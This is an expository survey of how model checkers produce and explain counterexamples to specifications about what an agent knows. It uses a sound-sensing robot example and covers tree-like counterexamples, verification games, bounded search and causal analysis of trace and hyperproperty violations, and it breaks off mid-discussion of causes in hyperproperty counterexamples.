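# Using counterexamples to explain why a learned agent violates a safety specification about its knowledge

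## What it means for an agent to know something, and how a model checker tests it

Model checking is a method for finding out whether a system obeys a rule. An engineer builds a mathematical model of the system and writes the rule, or specification, as a formula of logic. A program called a model checker then works through the behaviours that the model allows. If the formula is false, the program can usually return a counterexample, which is one run of the model, or several linked runs, that shows the violation.

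Most specifications describe events in the world, such as two trains never meeting in a tunnel. Some describe what an agent knows, such as the rule that a robot may enter a room only if it knows the room is empty. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) dates the first work on model checking for knowledge to 1999, and several tools for it now exist.

This matters for learned agents because nobody writes their behaviour down. Training produces the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action, and the policy is usually a neural network. A counterexample seems a natural way to explain why an agent broke a rule about its knowledge, but views differ on whether the complete counterexample is the explanation or whether an explanation has to pick out the cause of the failure inside it. It is also unclear how to apply a knowledge rule to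 a network. An analyst can ascribe knowledge to the trained network from outside, check a smaller model extracted from it, or require the agent to represent its beliefs in an identifiable part of itself. No published study seems to have combined a knowledge specification, a trained network and an explained counterexample, so the evidence comes from work on one or two of these at a time.

### A robot outside a room

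Most of the difficulties appear in a small example. A robot with a sound sensor stands outside a room. It takes two readings, each either "quiet" or "noise", and then may enter. Four runs are possible.

| Run | In the room | Readings | Room when the robot decides | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | quiet, quiet | empty | enters | enters |
| 2 | A person walks, then stands still | noise, quiet | occupied | enters | stays out |
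| 3 | A person keeps walking | noise, noise | occupied | stays out | stays out |
| 4 | Nobody; a fan runs, then stops | noise, quiet | empty | enters | stays out |

Under policy A the robot enters if the latest reading is quiet, while under policy B it enters only if both readings are quiet. The rule is "always, if enter then K clear", where "enter" means the robot is about to go in, "clear" means the room is empty, and K stands for "the robot knows that". The robot cannot move before the second reading, so all four runs reach the decision under either policy.

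### The truth condition for knowledge

The usual definition of K comes from distributed computing, where each of many processors sees part of the system. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the definition using the following terms. A global state is a snapshot of the entire system at one instant. A run assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a system R is the set of all runs that can happen. A situation, which Moses calls a "point", is a run together with a time, written (r, t).

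Every global state includes a local state for each agent, which is the information credited to that agent at that moment. Agent i's local state in the situation (r, t) is written r_i(t). Whatever no agent's local state contains, such as the person or the fan, belongs to the environment. Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent if it has the same local state in both. Then:

K_i p is true at (r, t) exactly when p is true at every situation (r′, t′) of R for which r′_i(t′) = r_i(t).

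In run 4, the room is empty at the moment of decision, so "clear" is true. The robot's readings were noise, then quiet. Run 2 produces the same two readings, but a person is standing in the room. If the robot has only its readings to go on, it can't tell the two runs apart, so "K clear" is false in run 4. Run 2 supplies an alternative situation, which here means a reachable situation that the robot can't distinguish from the actual one and in which the supposedly known fact is false. One alternative situation is enough to refute a claim to knowledge, but establishing the claim requires checking every reachable situation that the robot can't distinguish from the actual one.

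Under this definition, an agent can know only what is true, because every situation is indistinguishable from itself. The agent also knows every logical truth, and it always knows whether it knows something. In *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, Raimondi calls this a very strong notion of knowledge, but a suitable one for questions such as what an eavesdropper could work out.

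The definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so Moses can apply it to the switch of a bed lamp. In the off position the switch "knows" that the lamp is dark, and in the on position it knows that the lamp is lit only if the system contains no run with a burnt-out lamp. This is better called ascribed knowledge, because an observer credits it to the agent from outside. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, contrast it with an interpretation in which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. A claim about the world held in an identifiable part of an agent is a stored belief, which can be false.

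Ascribed knowledge is convenient for studying a neural network because one can ask whether the network knows that the room is clear without locating anything in its weights. But the answer may have little to do with what the network can use. Halpern and Moses similarly point out that ascribed knowledge takes no account of a processor's computing power, and that a definition of knowledge often must do so if knowledge is supposed to match the actions the processor can perform.

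### Why only reachable situations count

The truth condition ranges only over the situations of R, so changing R can change what an agent knows. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. If messages in this system sometimes get lost or arrive late, Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has the message, but she does if every message arrives in exactly one step. Her run is identical in both cases, and only the set of other possible runs differs.

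In Lomuscio and Penczek's version of the train example, each train is away from the tunnel, waiting or in the tunnel, and a controller shows a green or a red light. One combination of these local states has both trains in the tunnel. If that combination counted, train 1 could never know that it was alone in the tunnel, because its local state would be the same whether or not train 2 was there. But the definition includes only global states reachable from the initial one, and the controller makes this combination unreachable. So when train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is elsewhere, without seeing it.

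So the person who writes the model decides much of what the agent knows. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, remark that such models usually take the viewpoint of an all-seeing outside observer, typically the system's designer. But a designer may leave out runs that can happen, and removing runs from R can only add to an agent's knowledge of plain facts. If whoever modelled the room forgot that people sometimes stand still, run 2 would disappear, and in run 4 the robot would "know" that the room is clear, with the same sensor and policy as before. The agents' behaviour also helps determine which runs can happen, so retraining a network can change what it knows even if the sensors and surroundings stay the same.

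### What goes into the local state

The truth condition does not specify what the local state contains. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) considers three options: the current observation alone, which gives latest-reading knowledge; the current observation together with the time; and the whole sequence of observations so far, which gives perfect-recall knowledge. When the robot decides in run 4, its local state is "quiet" for latest-reading knowledge and "noise, quiet" for perfect-recall knowledge, and the choice between them can change whether a policy passes. Both definitions leave out the action that the robot is about to take, because otherwise its own decision to go in would count as evidence about the room.

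Perfect recall in this literature is normally synchronous, meaning that two observation sequences match only if they have the same length. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2014) points out that the agent can therefore tell that the system has taken a step even when its observation stays the same.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that if an agent with perfect recall knows p now, then at every later time it knows that p held at some point. This is because two observation sequences that agree up to the later time also agree up to the earlier one, so later observations cannot bring back a possibility that earlier ones excluded. The agent may still not know whether p holds now. For example, a robot that knew an hour ago that the room was clear may not know whether it is clear now. With latest-reading knowledge, an agent can even forget that p ever held. In an example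 from Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, a fault shows up as one blank observation in an otherwise constant stream, and a memoryless observer no longer knows that the fault occurred once the stream returns to normal.

Knowledge rules also need a way of talking about time, and two logics supply it. CTLK adds K to a branching-time logic, in which formulas speak about the possible continuations from a state. Its operator AG means "on every path, at every step". The rule for the trains, in CTLK, is

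AG(train1_in_tunnel → K₁ ¬train2_in_tunnel),

that is, whenever train 1 is in the tunnel it knows that train 2 is not.

KLTL adds K to linear-time temporal logic (LTL), in which a formula describes a single run and a system satisfies it if all runs do. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, define KLTL with synchronous perfect recall. A typical KLTL formula comes from fault diagnosis:

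G(f → F K P f).

Here G means "always", F "now or at some later time" and P "now or at some earlier time", so the formula requires that whenever a fault f occurs, the observer will eventually know that one has occurred. Bollig and colleagues give a system that satisfies this formula but violates every version that sets a deadline, because after a fault the observations can look normal for arbitrarily long before they change permanently.

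The robot's rule can be written in either logic, as AG(enter → K clear) or as G(enter → K clear). The choice of logic does not determine the kind of knowledge, though. In CTLK, the modeller decides what the local state contains, and Jamroga and Penczek define LTLK, a linear-time logic whose K operator compares current local states rather than histories.

### What the model checker does

If the model has finitely many states and each fixes the robot's local state, the test is quite mechanical. Raimondi explains how the model checker MCMAS does it. CTL already has an operator for "at every next step", and MCMAS treats K in the same way, except that it follows links between indistinguishable states instead of steps in time. For the robot's rule this comes to the following:

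1. Compute the set of reachable states.
2. Collect the reachable states in which "clear" is false.
3. Add every reachable state that shares the robot's local state with one of these. "K clear" is false throughout the enlarged collection.
4. Look in that collection for a state in which "enter" is true.

If the last step finds nothing, the rule holds. Under policy A it finds, among others, the moment of decision in run 4. The path to that moment is not an adequate counterexample by itself, because the alternative situation lies on a different run. Counterexamples to knowledge rules therefore branch, and MCMAS displays them as trees.

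Under perfect recall, observation sequences can grow without limit, so no finite list of local states can cover them. The solution is to track the set of states the system could be in, given the observations so far. A finite system has only finitely many such sets. After "noise, quiet", the set contains one state with a motionless person and one with a stopped fan, so the robot does not know that the room is clear. Bollig uses this idea to build a finite automaton, which he calls a knowledge monitor, that reads the agent's observations and accepts exactly when the agent knows the formula in question.

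The size of the model is generally the obstacle to checking it. Engineers describe a model by a program with variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Compact symbolic representations help a good deal. An earlier survey, *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007), reports that model checkers could handle an anonymous-messaging protocol with eight participants, a model of about 10³⁶ states.

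Perfect recall also makes checking harder, and how much harder depends on the formula. For formulas about the present and future, Bollig and colleagues cite a known result that the computation needed outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials if one agent's knowledge can be nested inside another's without limit. If different agents' knowledge never nests, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a checker needs only memory polynomial in the size of the input. Bollig and colleagues prove that adding operators about the past makes the non-nesting case EXPSPACE-complete, so a checker may need exponential memory, and that the problem is this hard even with one agent and one occurrence of K. The robot's rule has one agent and no past operators, so it belongs to the PSPACE case.

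In practice, the choice of tool may determine which kind of knowledge is checked, even if the user never considered the alternatives. In 2013, Huang and van der Meyden listed one epistemic model checker, MCK, that supported all three kinds they considered. MCMAS, Verics and MCTK supported only knowledge based on the current observation.

### Trained policies and their memory

A learned agent usually works under partial observability: its observations depend on the state of the environment but do not reveal all of it. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, define a policy for this setting as a function from the sequence of observations so far to an action. A network does not store the whole sequence. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that serves as its memory. At each step it takes in the new observation and the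 old hidden state, and puts out an action and a new hidden state:

r(oₜ, hₜ) = (aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

A feed-forward network has no hidden state, so its action depends only on the current observation. It could carry out policy A, but policy B needs at least one bit of memory to record whether the first reading was quiet.

The hidden state is thus another candidate for the local state, and Moses offers a rule of thumb that favours it, namely that the local state should contain the local information the agent may use in deciding what to do. If the network always starts from the same hidden state and updates it deterministically, its memory is a function of its observations. Two situations with the same observation history then always produce the same hidden state, and situations with different histories may do so too. We can therefore ascribe to the network at most the knowledge it would have with perfect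 recall, at least about plain facts about the world. How much of that knowledge it has depends on what training has led it to keep.

Hosseini and colleagues check networks of both kinds against full LTL, on reinforcement-learning benchmarks with one or several agents. They prove that checking specifications with no time limit is undecidable in general, but offer procedures that settle some of these cases. Their work covers the trained network and partial observability but not knowledge, since their formulas describe the state of the environment and contain no K. They remark that adding hidden states to the logic would be trivial. Adding K would be harder, because whether the agent knows something on one run depends on what happens on other runs.

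### Rules about the world and rules about knowledge

"Never enter an occupied room" is a rule about the world, written AG(enter → clear). A single run is enough to tell whether the robot broke it, and under policy A the robot breaks it in run 2. "Enter only if you know that the room is clear" is a rule about knowledge, and under policy A the robot breaks it in both run 2 and run 4. In run 4 the room is empty and the robot harms no one, so a recording of that run alone would not reveal the violation. To find it, one has to compare run 4 with run 2, where the same readings lead the robot to enter an occupied room.

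Over a whole system, the two rules are closer than this suggests. Whatever an agent knows is true, so a policy that satisfies the knowledge rule also satisfies the rule about the world. Moses proves a converse, the knowledge of preconditions principle, and illustrates it with a cash machine that must pay out only to customers in credit. The specification doesn't mention knowledge, but if the machine ever paid without knowing that the customer had credit, it would also pay in an indistinguishable situation where the customer had none, which would violate the specification. So when the machine cannot reach the bank, it has to refuse even a customer with plenty of money.

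The last step assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it acts. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) treats deterministic protocols of this kind, where a process in the same local state performs the same actions. Under this assumption, the system as a whole either satisfies both rules or violates both, and the only difference is that more runs fail the knowledge rule, including the lucky ones. Without the assumption, the proof fails. The assumption can be false for a policy that picks its actions at random or uses information that the analyst left out of the local state. Policy B uses both readings, so the principle covers it only if the robot's local state contains both.

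## A complete counterexample as the explanation

Suppose a model checker reports that policy A breaks the rule "always, if enter then K clear" and prints run 1 as its evidence. In run 1 the robot hears quiet twice and goes into an empty room. Nothing looks wrong, and a reader might well conclude that the checker has a bug. But under latest-reading knowledge the report is correct, because run 2 also ends with the reading "quiet", and there a person is standing in the room. (Under perfect recall, run 1 satisfies the rule, because no other run produces the readings "quiet, quiet".)

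To refute "K clear" in run 1, a counterexample therefore needs the actual situation, in which the robot is about to enter; an alternative situation, which run 2 supplies; and a path from an initial state to that alternative. Without the path, a reader who sees "person in the room, latest reading quiet" can't tell whether this can happen or is unreachable, like two trains in the tunnel at once. The path shows that it can happen, since the person walks, which gives noise, and then stands still.

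In *Producing explanations for rich logics*, Busard and Pecheur (2018) call a counterexample complete if it provides all the information needed to understand the result of the check. They complain that standard model checkers return only single runs. On this view, the three parts together are the explanation.

There is a good case for using a complete counterexample as the explanation. It is a proof, which a reader can check against the model step by step without trusting the program that found it. It also shows which parts of the model matter to the verdict. Busard (2017), in *Symbolic model checking of multi-modal logics*, proves for a later version of these structures that an explanation establishes its formula in every model that it fits, whatever else the model contains. Policy A would still break the rule if we added more fans, more people and a hundred further runs to the robot's world,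 as long as runs 1 and 2 remained possible with the same readings. Finally, the alternative situation shows a designer what information the robot lacks. The robot does not distinguish an empty room from one with a motionless person, so the designer could make it remember and use the first reading, as policy B does, or add a sensor that detects people who stand still.

Those who hold the rival view accept most of this, but they think an explanation must also identify what in this structure caused the failure.

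### Building the tree

Busard and Pecheur (2012), in *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking*, work the idea out for CTLK under the name of tree-like annotated counterexamples. Like MCMAS, they treat a link between indistinguishable states as one more kind of step. They translate CTLK into Action-Restricted CTL (ARCTL), a branching-time logic for systems with labelled transitions, whose formulas can speak about paths that use only certain labels. The translated model keeps the original states. A transition labelled RUN is a step in time, BACK is the same step in reverse, and each agent has a label that links states in which its local state is the same. For the robot, "K clear" becomes

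A_Robot X (Reachable → clear),

that is, every state one Robot-step away is clear if it is reachable. "Reachable" abbreviates E_BACK F Init, which means that some series of backward steps leads to an initial state.

A counterexample to a rule is a witness for the rule's negation. The negation of the robot's rule is

E_RUN F (enter ∧ E_Robot X (Reachable ∧ ¬clear)),

where E means "on some path" and X "at the next state". Busard and Pecheur's algorithm, called *explain*, takes a model, a state and a formula that is true in that state, and works through the formula from the outside in. Here it could proceed as follows:

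1. For E_RUN F, it finds a path in time to a state where the bracketed part is true. Say it finds run 1 up to the decision.
2. In the last state of that path, it has to explain both halves of the conjunction. "Enter" is a plain fact, so it writes "enter" beside the state.
3. For E_Robot X, it finds a suitable state that the robot cannot distinguish from this one. It picks the decision in run 2 and adds a link.
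4. At the new state it writes "¬clear" and, for "Reachable", adds the path back to the start of run 2.

The result has six states, in two chains of three with a link between their ends. Each branch is labelled with the part of the formula it supports. The algorithm handles the remaining cases in the same way. For "p or q", it explains whichever half is true. To explain why something stays true forever on some path, it finds a path that ends in a loop and explains why that thing is true at every state along it.

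Busard and Pecheur call a counterexample adequate if it matches the model and explains the formula. It matches the model if its states are states of the model and its steps are transitions of the model. It explains the formula if it has the shape the formula requires and the facts written beside its states are true there. Run 1 alone matches the model but does not explain the violation. A tree that reached the occupied room by an impossible step could have the right shape but would not match the model. Busard and Pecheur state that *explain* always returns an adequate structure, and they sketch the proof for formulas that use only existential operators, which assert that some path or some linked state exists. Such a formula has an adequate witness exactly when it is true.

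### Showing that an agent never finds out

The robot's rule is easy to refute because a single moment of ignorance breaks it. A rule that an agent must eventually come to know something is harder to refute. In an example from Busard and Pecheur, Alice picks a number between 10 and 100, and Bob has to say whether it is prime after asking whether it is divisible by numbers of his choice. The specification is that Bob always ends up knowing whether the number is prime, and it fails if he gets only three questions. In the counterexample, the number is 19, and Bob hears "no" when he asks about 2, 3 and 5.

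The tree has to show that Bob is ignorant at every point of this game. Each state on the main path therefore links to two states that Bob cannot distinguish from it, one with a prime number and one with a non-prime. Each of these two states has its own path from an initial state. After the third answer, for example, 49 fits everything Bob has heard as well as 19 does. One can work out the repair from this alternative, since a fourth question, about 7, would tell Bob whether the number is prime, for any number in the range.

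Their other main example is the dining cryptographers protocol. Three diners want to find out whether one of them or the National Security Agency paid the bill, without revealing which diner it was. Each flips a coin that only she and her right-hand neighbour can see, then announces whether the two coins she sees are the same. A diner who paid announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the three paid. Busard and Pecheur check the claim that if diner *a* did not pay, she will eventually know that *b* paid or know that *c* did. The claim is false, as it should be, because the protocol is meant to keep the payer anonymous. The counterexample is a path that ends in a loop. Every state on the path is linked to a state in which *b* did not pay and another in which *c* did not, and *a* cannot distinguish either from the state on the path. An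 ordinary model checker would have printed only the path, a list of coins and announcements from which it is very hard to see why *a* stays ignorant.

These trees grow quickly. Busard and Pecheur also consider formulas in which one diner knows whether another knows whether somebody paid. With three nested operators of this kind, the counterexample has 75 nodes and 37 branches, which is already a lot to read. Each further operator adds 24 nodes, so with eight it has 195 nodes and 97 branches. In the worst case, the main path may pass through all |S| states of the model, each state on it may need a branch just as long, and so on for every level of nesting, so the number of nodes can reach the order of |S| to the power of the formula's length. With 100 states and three levels, that would mean about a million nodes.

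Rules like the robot's avoid this blow-up. Refuting "always, if p then K q" for plain facts p and q requires showing ignorance in only one state, so two paths and a link are enough however large the model is. The blow-up comes from "eventually knows" and from knowledge about knowledge. For those cases, Busard and Pecheur let the user limit the depth of the tree or leave out branches for some operators, and their viewer can fold branches. They built the generator as an extension of NuSMV, an open-source model checker.

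### Losing an argument with the model checker

The user can explore the counterexample's structure instead of seeing it drawn in full. In *Model Checking Games for a Fair Branching-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden argue that counterexamples with several runs are hard to present and to understand, and they turn the check into a game between the user and the system. At each point, one player is the verifier, who claims that a formula is true in some state, and the other is the refuter. The user starts as the verifier of the whole specification.

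When a player claims that K p is true in a state s, the refuter names a state t that the agent cannot distinguish from s. The players then swap roles, and the one who named t must defend the claims that p is false in t, that t is reachable, and that t is fair. The opponent chooses which claim to contest. A state is fair if the system can continue from it in a way that satisfies the modeller's long-run assumptions, for instance that a channel does not lose messages forever.

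Suppose the user claims that policy A obeys the rule. The system answers with run 1, in which it claims the robot enters the room without knowing that it is clear. The user replies that the robot does know, since the reading was quiet, and the system points to the decision in run 2. If the user denies that the room is occupied in that state, the point can be checked immediately in the model. If the user denies that the state is reachable, the system produces the path on which the person walks and then stops. The user loses either way, but their choice of objection is informative. Someone who had assumed that people always make noise will contest reachability and learn that in the model people can be silent.

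Huang and van der Meyden prove that every play on a finite model ends, and that a specification is false in the model exactly when the system has a winning strategy. A user with a false specification will therefore lose however they play, and can try different defences until the error becomes clear. Some moves require a player to name an entire path at once, which is hard for a person, so in a variant of the game players build certain paths step by step. Plays of this variant can go on forever, because a user trying to show that an unreachable state is reachable can keep stepping backwards around a loop. The specification is then false exactly when the system has a strategy that never loses a finite play, so the user learns of the error from being unable to win.

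The game shows the user much less at once than the tree does. But each play covers only one line of the proof, so the user has to keep playing until they believe no other defence would have worked. Huang and van der Meyden built the game into MCK with an algorithm that lists every reachable state, which is feasible only for small models. They report no user studies, so the claim that people learn by losing is plausible but untested in their work.

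### What MCMAS returns, and how bounded search works

MCMAS produces less complete counterexamples. When K p fails in a state, the algorithm published in *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) collects the reachable states that the agent cannot distinguish from that one, keeps those in which p is false, and returns any one of them. It doesn't return a path to the chosen state, so the reader has to trust that the state is reachable. MCMAS then draws the counterexample as a graph, in which the user can hide the details of some agents. As Busard and Pecheur point out, the graph doesn't show which part of the formula each branch supports.

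MCMAS may return any indistinguishable state where p is false, including the actual state, since every state is indistinguishable from itself. Under policy A, a checker could therefore report run 2 by itself. That counterexample is also complete, but it shows a robot walking in on a person and reveals nothing about the ignorance in run 1. Completeness guarantees that the reader can verify the violation, but not that the checker has chosen the most instructive one. Busard lists this arbitrary choice among the weaknesses of his own trees.

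Even so, counterexamples of this kind have been useful in practice. Lomuscio and colleagues describe a project that automatically translated authentication protocols into the input language of MCMAS, with the protocols' goals written as formulas about knowledge. The tool confirmed known bugs in several protocols, and the researchers report that an analyst could easily derive an attack from its output.

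MCK can export the entire state graph, but according to Busard this helps only with very small models. It can also search for a counterexample directly through bounded model checking, which looks for a counterexample made of runs of length at most k. MCK encodes the question of whether one exists as a propositional formula and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for variable values that make the formula true. If there are none, MCK increases k.

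In *Improved Bounded Model Checking for a Fair Branching-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic*, Huang, Luo and van der Meyden require a further run to show that an agent does not know a fact. This run must start in an initial state and pass through a state that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one and in which the fact is false. The solver finds that state and the path to it together. For the robot, it would look for one run that reaches "enter" and another in which the robot has the same local state but the room is occupied. Huang and colleagues prove that a specification in their logic is false exactly when the search succeeds for some bound k no larger than the size of the model.

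Their main contribution is a shorter encoding. Earlier encodings grew exponentially with nesting depth d, by a factor of about k^(d+2). The new one assigns a run to each claim in advance and describes shared parts once, so its size grows with k² whatever the depth. They tested it on the dining cryptographers, on two generals who exchange acknowledgements over an unreliable channel, and on a pursuit game. It was roughly ten times faster than the oldest encoding on two of the cryptographer specifications and a hundred times faster on two of the specifications for the generals. MCK's older method, which computes sets of states symbolically, was faster on every version of the pursuit game but did not finish for more than 18 cryptographers.

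The pursuit game also shows that a complete counterexample can be larger than necessary. A pursuer patrols a line of positions numbered 0 to n and sees only its own position, while an evader moves at random. One specification says that once the evader has been found, the pursuer knows the evader is at position 0, or knows it is at position 1, and so on. To refute this, the encoding follows the wording of the formula and provides for n + 2 runs, the actual one and an alternative for every position. With n = 20, that makes 22 runs of 12 states each. A person explaining the failure would need only two runs. The evader's position in the actual run refutes every claim to know that it is somewhere else, and one alternative run with the evader elsewhere refutes the remaining claim.

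### Where completeness gives out

Suppose the robot may enter only if it knows that it will be able to get out again. A counterexample would lead to an alternative situation in which the robot can never get out. No single path can show this, because it is a claim about every continuation. Busard and Pecheur label the state in their trees with the claim but don't explain it. They think such universal claims could be explained in principle, but expect that the resulting structure would usually be huge and unmanageable. MCMAS also leaves these claims unexplained.

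Knowledge is itself a universal claim, so these counterexamples explain less when a rule forbids knowledge. For example, the rule that an eavesdropper must never know a key fails when the eavesdropper knows it, and the tree can only label the state with that fact. The logic that Huang and colleagues use for bounded search excludes such rules altogether. These counterexamples therefore explain well why an agent is ignorant, but poorly why it knows something. That is tolerable for the robot's rule, where ignorance is the problem, but it would not be for a rule about privacy.

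In theory, Busard's thesis closes the gap. It uses the µ-calculus, a general logic into which CTLK and many other logics can be translated. An explanation is a graph whose nodes pair states with formulas, and for a universal claim it includes every relevant successor. Busard proves that an adequate explanation exists exactly when the formula is true. Because the graphs can be very large, users can leave parts of them closed and choose which to open. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for completeness, since the reader then sees only a selection that somebody has to choose. The thesis demonstrates the framework on a logic of agents' strategies rather than on CTLK. Finding the smallest complete explanation is also generally impractical. Busard cites a proof that this problem is NP-hard for a closely related kind of graph, so no efficient method for it is known.

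Generating the evidence can also take far longer than getting a yes or no. Stramaglia, Keiren and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evidence Generation for Modal μ-Calculus Model Checking (extended version)*, start from a method that builds the information needed for an explanation into the equations that the checker solves. In a small example with a parameter set to 1,000, this gives a single node 1,998 extra dependencies, and some large models took impractically long to solve. They instead solve the yes-or-no problem first, then use the answer to discard most of the extra information. With a symbolic solver for the first step, they obtained evidence in cases where the older method could not, although they did not test formulas about knowledge.

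All the demonstrations on knowledge rules use systems that people designed. Alice and Bob, the diners and the pursuer follow fixed rules, and even the automatically translated protocols started as written descriptions. Each model has finitely many states, and its author decided what each agent's local state contains. Bob, for example, remembers Alice's answers because the model gives him a variable for them. A trained network doesn't come with a finite list of states or an agreed local state. Whoever builds the model has to supply both, and requiring a counterexample to match the model doesn't test those choices.

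## Finding the cause of the failure inside a counterexample

Even a complete counterexample to an accurate model doesn't show which of its details caused the failure. All of them are part of the proof, but some could change without preventing the failure. If the robot knows only its latest reading, for example, the first reading in run 1 or run 2 could have been the opposite and the rule would still have failed. The tree doesn't mark such details, so a designer has to work out which ones mattered before concluding that the robot needs a sensor for motionless people.

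An explanation should identify the events that made the rule fail, and this matters more as counterexamples grow. A reader can verify every node of Busard and Pecheur's 75-node tree for the diners and still not know which coin mattered. Labelling the branches with parts of the formula doesn't solve the problem, because the decisive event may not appear in the formula. Anyone who wants to repair the system also needs to know what caused the failure to decide what to change.

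### What counts as an actual cause

The simplest test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. This test fails when something else would have produced the same effect. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, retells an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown hers, so by this test her throw did not cause it to shatter.

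The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. It starts from a causal model M, in which some variables get their values from outside (the context u) and an equation fixes each of the others. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a chosen value. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use the version that Halpern published in 2015. In it, X = x is an actual cause of an event φ if three conditions hold:

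- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the cause and the effect happened.
- **AC2:** For some other value x′, and some set W of other variables whose actual values are w, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we change X and hold W where it was, the effect goes away.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 is needed because X may be several variables at once. The set W, called a contingency, lets the definition handle a backup cause such as Billy's throw. In the example, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and hers does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit. But Billy's rock actually missed, and if we hold that fact fixed while removing Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still hits, whatever else we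 hold at its actual value.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition also lets W take values it did not actually have, and adds a condition to stop this from producing too many causes. Chockler notes that verification work up to 2016 used the original definition.

### Marking the responsible values on one run

In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (2009), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues applied the original definition to counterexamples from hardware verification. They had in mind an engineer checking a chip that someone else designed. The model checker returns a long trace, and the engineer has to find where the formula fails before anyone can debug the chip.

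Beer and colleagues treat the trace as a table with a row for each signal and a column for each clock cycle. Every cell is a variable with the value 0 or 1. A cell is critical if flipping it stops the trace from falsifying the formula. A cell is a cause if it is already critical, or if it becomes critical after we flip some other cells and the trace still falsifies the formula after those flips. The definition includes only cells whose value counts against the formula, and it covers only the first failure on the trace. The tool marks each cause with a red dot.

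The formula G(a ∧ b ∧ c) fails on a trace where all three signals are 0 from the start. No cell is critical, since flipping one leaves the other two at 0. But once we flip b and c to 1, a becomes critical, and the same goes for the other two. So all three get a dot in the first cycle.

Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so the tool approximates it to respond quickly enough for interactive use. It works through the formula recursively, ignores every part that is true at the point in question, and puts dots on the signals it reaches through the false parts. This takes time proportional to the length of the trace and of the formula. The result always includes every real cause but may include extra ones. For example, for the formula "a until (b until c)" and a trace where a holds in the first state and nothing holds afterwards, the tool puts a dot on b in the first state. That cell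 is not a cause, because no change to the other cells makes it critical.

The approximation seems to lose little accuracy in practice. It was exact on all three industrial-style formulas that Beer and colleagues timed, and Chockler says it goes wrong only on contrived examples. The computation took under two seconds for a simple condition on a trace of up to 5,000 cycles, and 70 seconds for a more complex formula on a trace of 1,000 cycles. The method became a standard feature of IBM's verification platform, RuleBase PE, whose users reported relying on the dots, though Beer and colleagues describe no controlled test.

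The causal model is a bigger limitation than the approximation, because it treats the cells as independent and includes no equations from the chip. If we flip a signal in cycle 9, every other value stays the same, even if the real chip would have reacted. The dots therefore show which values make the formula false, but not why the system produced them. Beer and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately, because a method that ignores the system works with any model checker.

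This trade-off is a bad one for rules about knowledge. A table of run 1 has rows for the reading, "clear" and "enter", but not for "K clear", because its value depends on other runs. We could compute that value separately and add a row for it, but the dots would then mark "enter" and "K clear" at the moment of decision. They would show the engineer only that the robot went in without knowing that the room was clear, which the model checker had already reported.

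### Failures that involve several runs

Most specifications are trace properties, which we can check one run at a time. A hyperproperty is a condition on the set of runs as a whole. The robot's rule is a hyperproperty because, when the robot's knowledge depends only on its latest reading, run 1 breaks the rule only because run 2 is possible.

The logic HyperLTL extends LTL with quantifiers over runs, and in it the robot's rule for latest-reading knowledge becomes

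∀π ∀π′ G((quiet_π ↔ quiet_π′) ∧ enter_π → clear_π′).

In words, for any two runs, whenever the readings agree and the robot enters in the first run, the room is clear in the second. The formula compares the runs at the same point in time, so it also assumes that the robot has a clock, which makes no difference here. Not every knowledge rule can be translated this way. HyperLTL has all its quantifiers at the front, whereas K can occur anywhere in a formula, and Finkbeiner and Siber cite a proof that KLTL and HyperLTL can each express properties that the other cannot.

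A counterexample to the robot's rule is then a pair of runs, and Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, show how to find causes in it. Their systems have inputs, which come from outside, and outputs, which the system computes. An event is the value of one input or output at one time on one of the runs. A candidate cause C is a set of input events that occur in the counterexample Γ. The test goes as follows:

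1. Flip every input in C and let the system recompute all the outputs.
2. If the changed runs together satisfy the formula, C passes.
3. If not, look for a contingency, a set W of outputs to reset to their values in Γ, after which the system carries on from the altered state. C passes if some W makes the runs satisfy the formula.
4. Keep C only if no smaller set passes.

In symbols, C and W must both hold in Γ, and intervene(Γ, C, W) ⊨ φ. This follows Halpern's 2015 definition. Checking it requires running the system again after each change, whereas computing the red dots does not.

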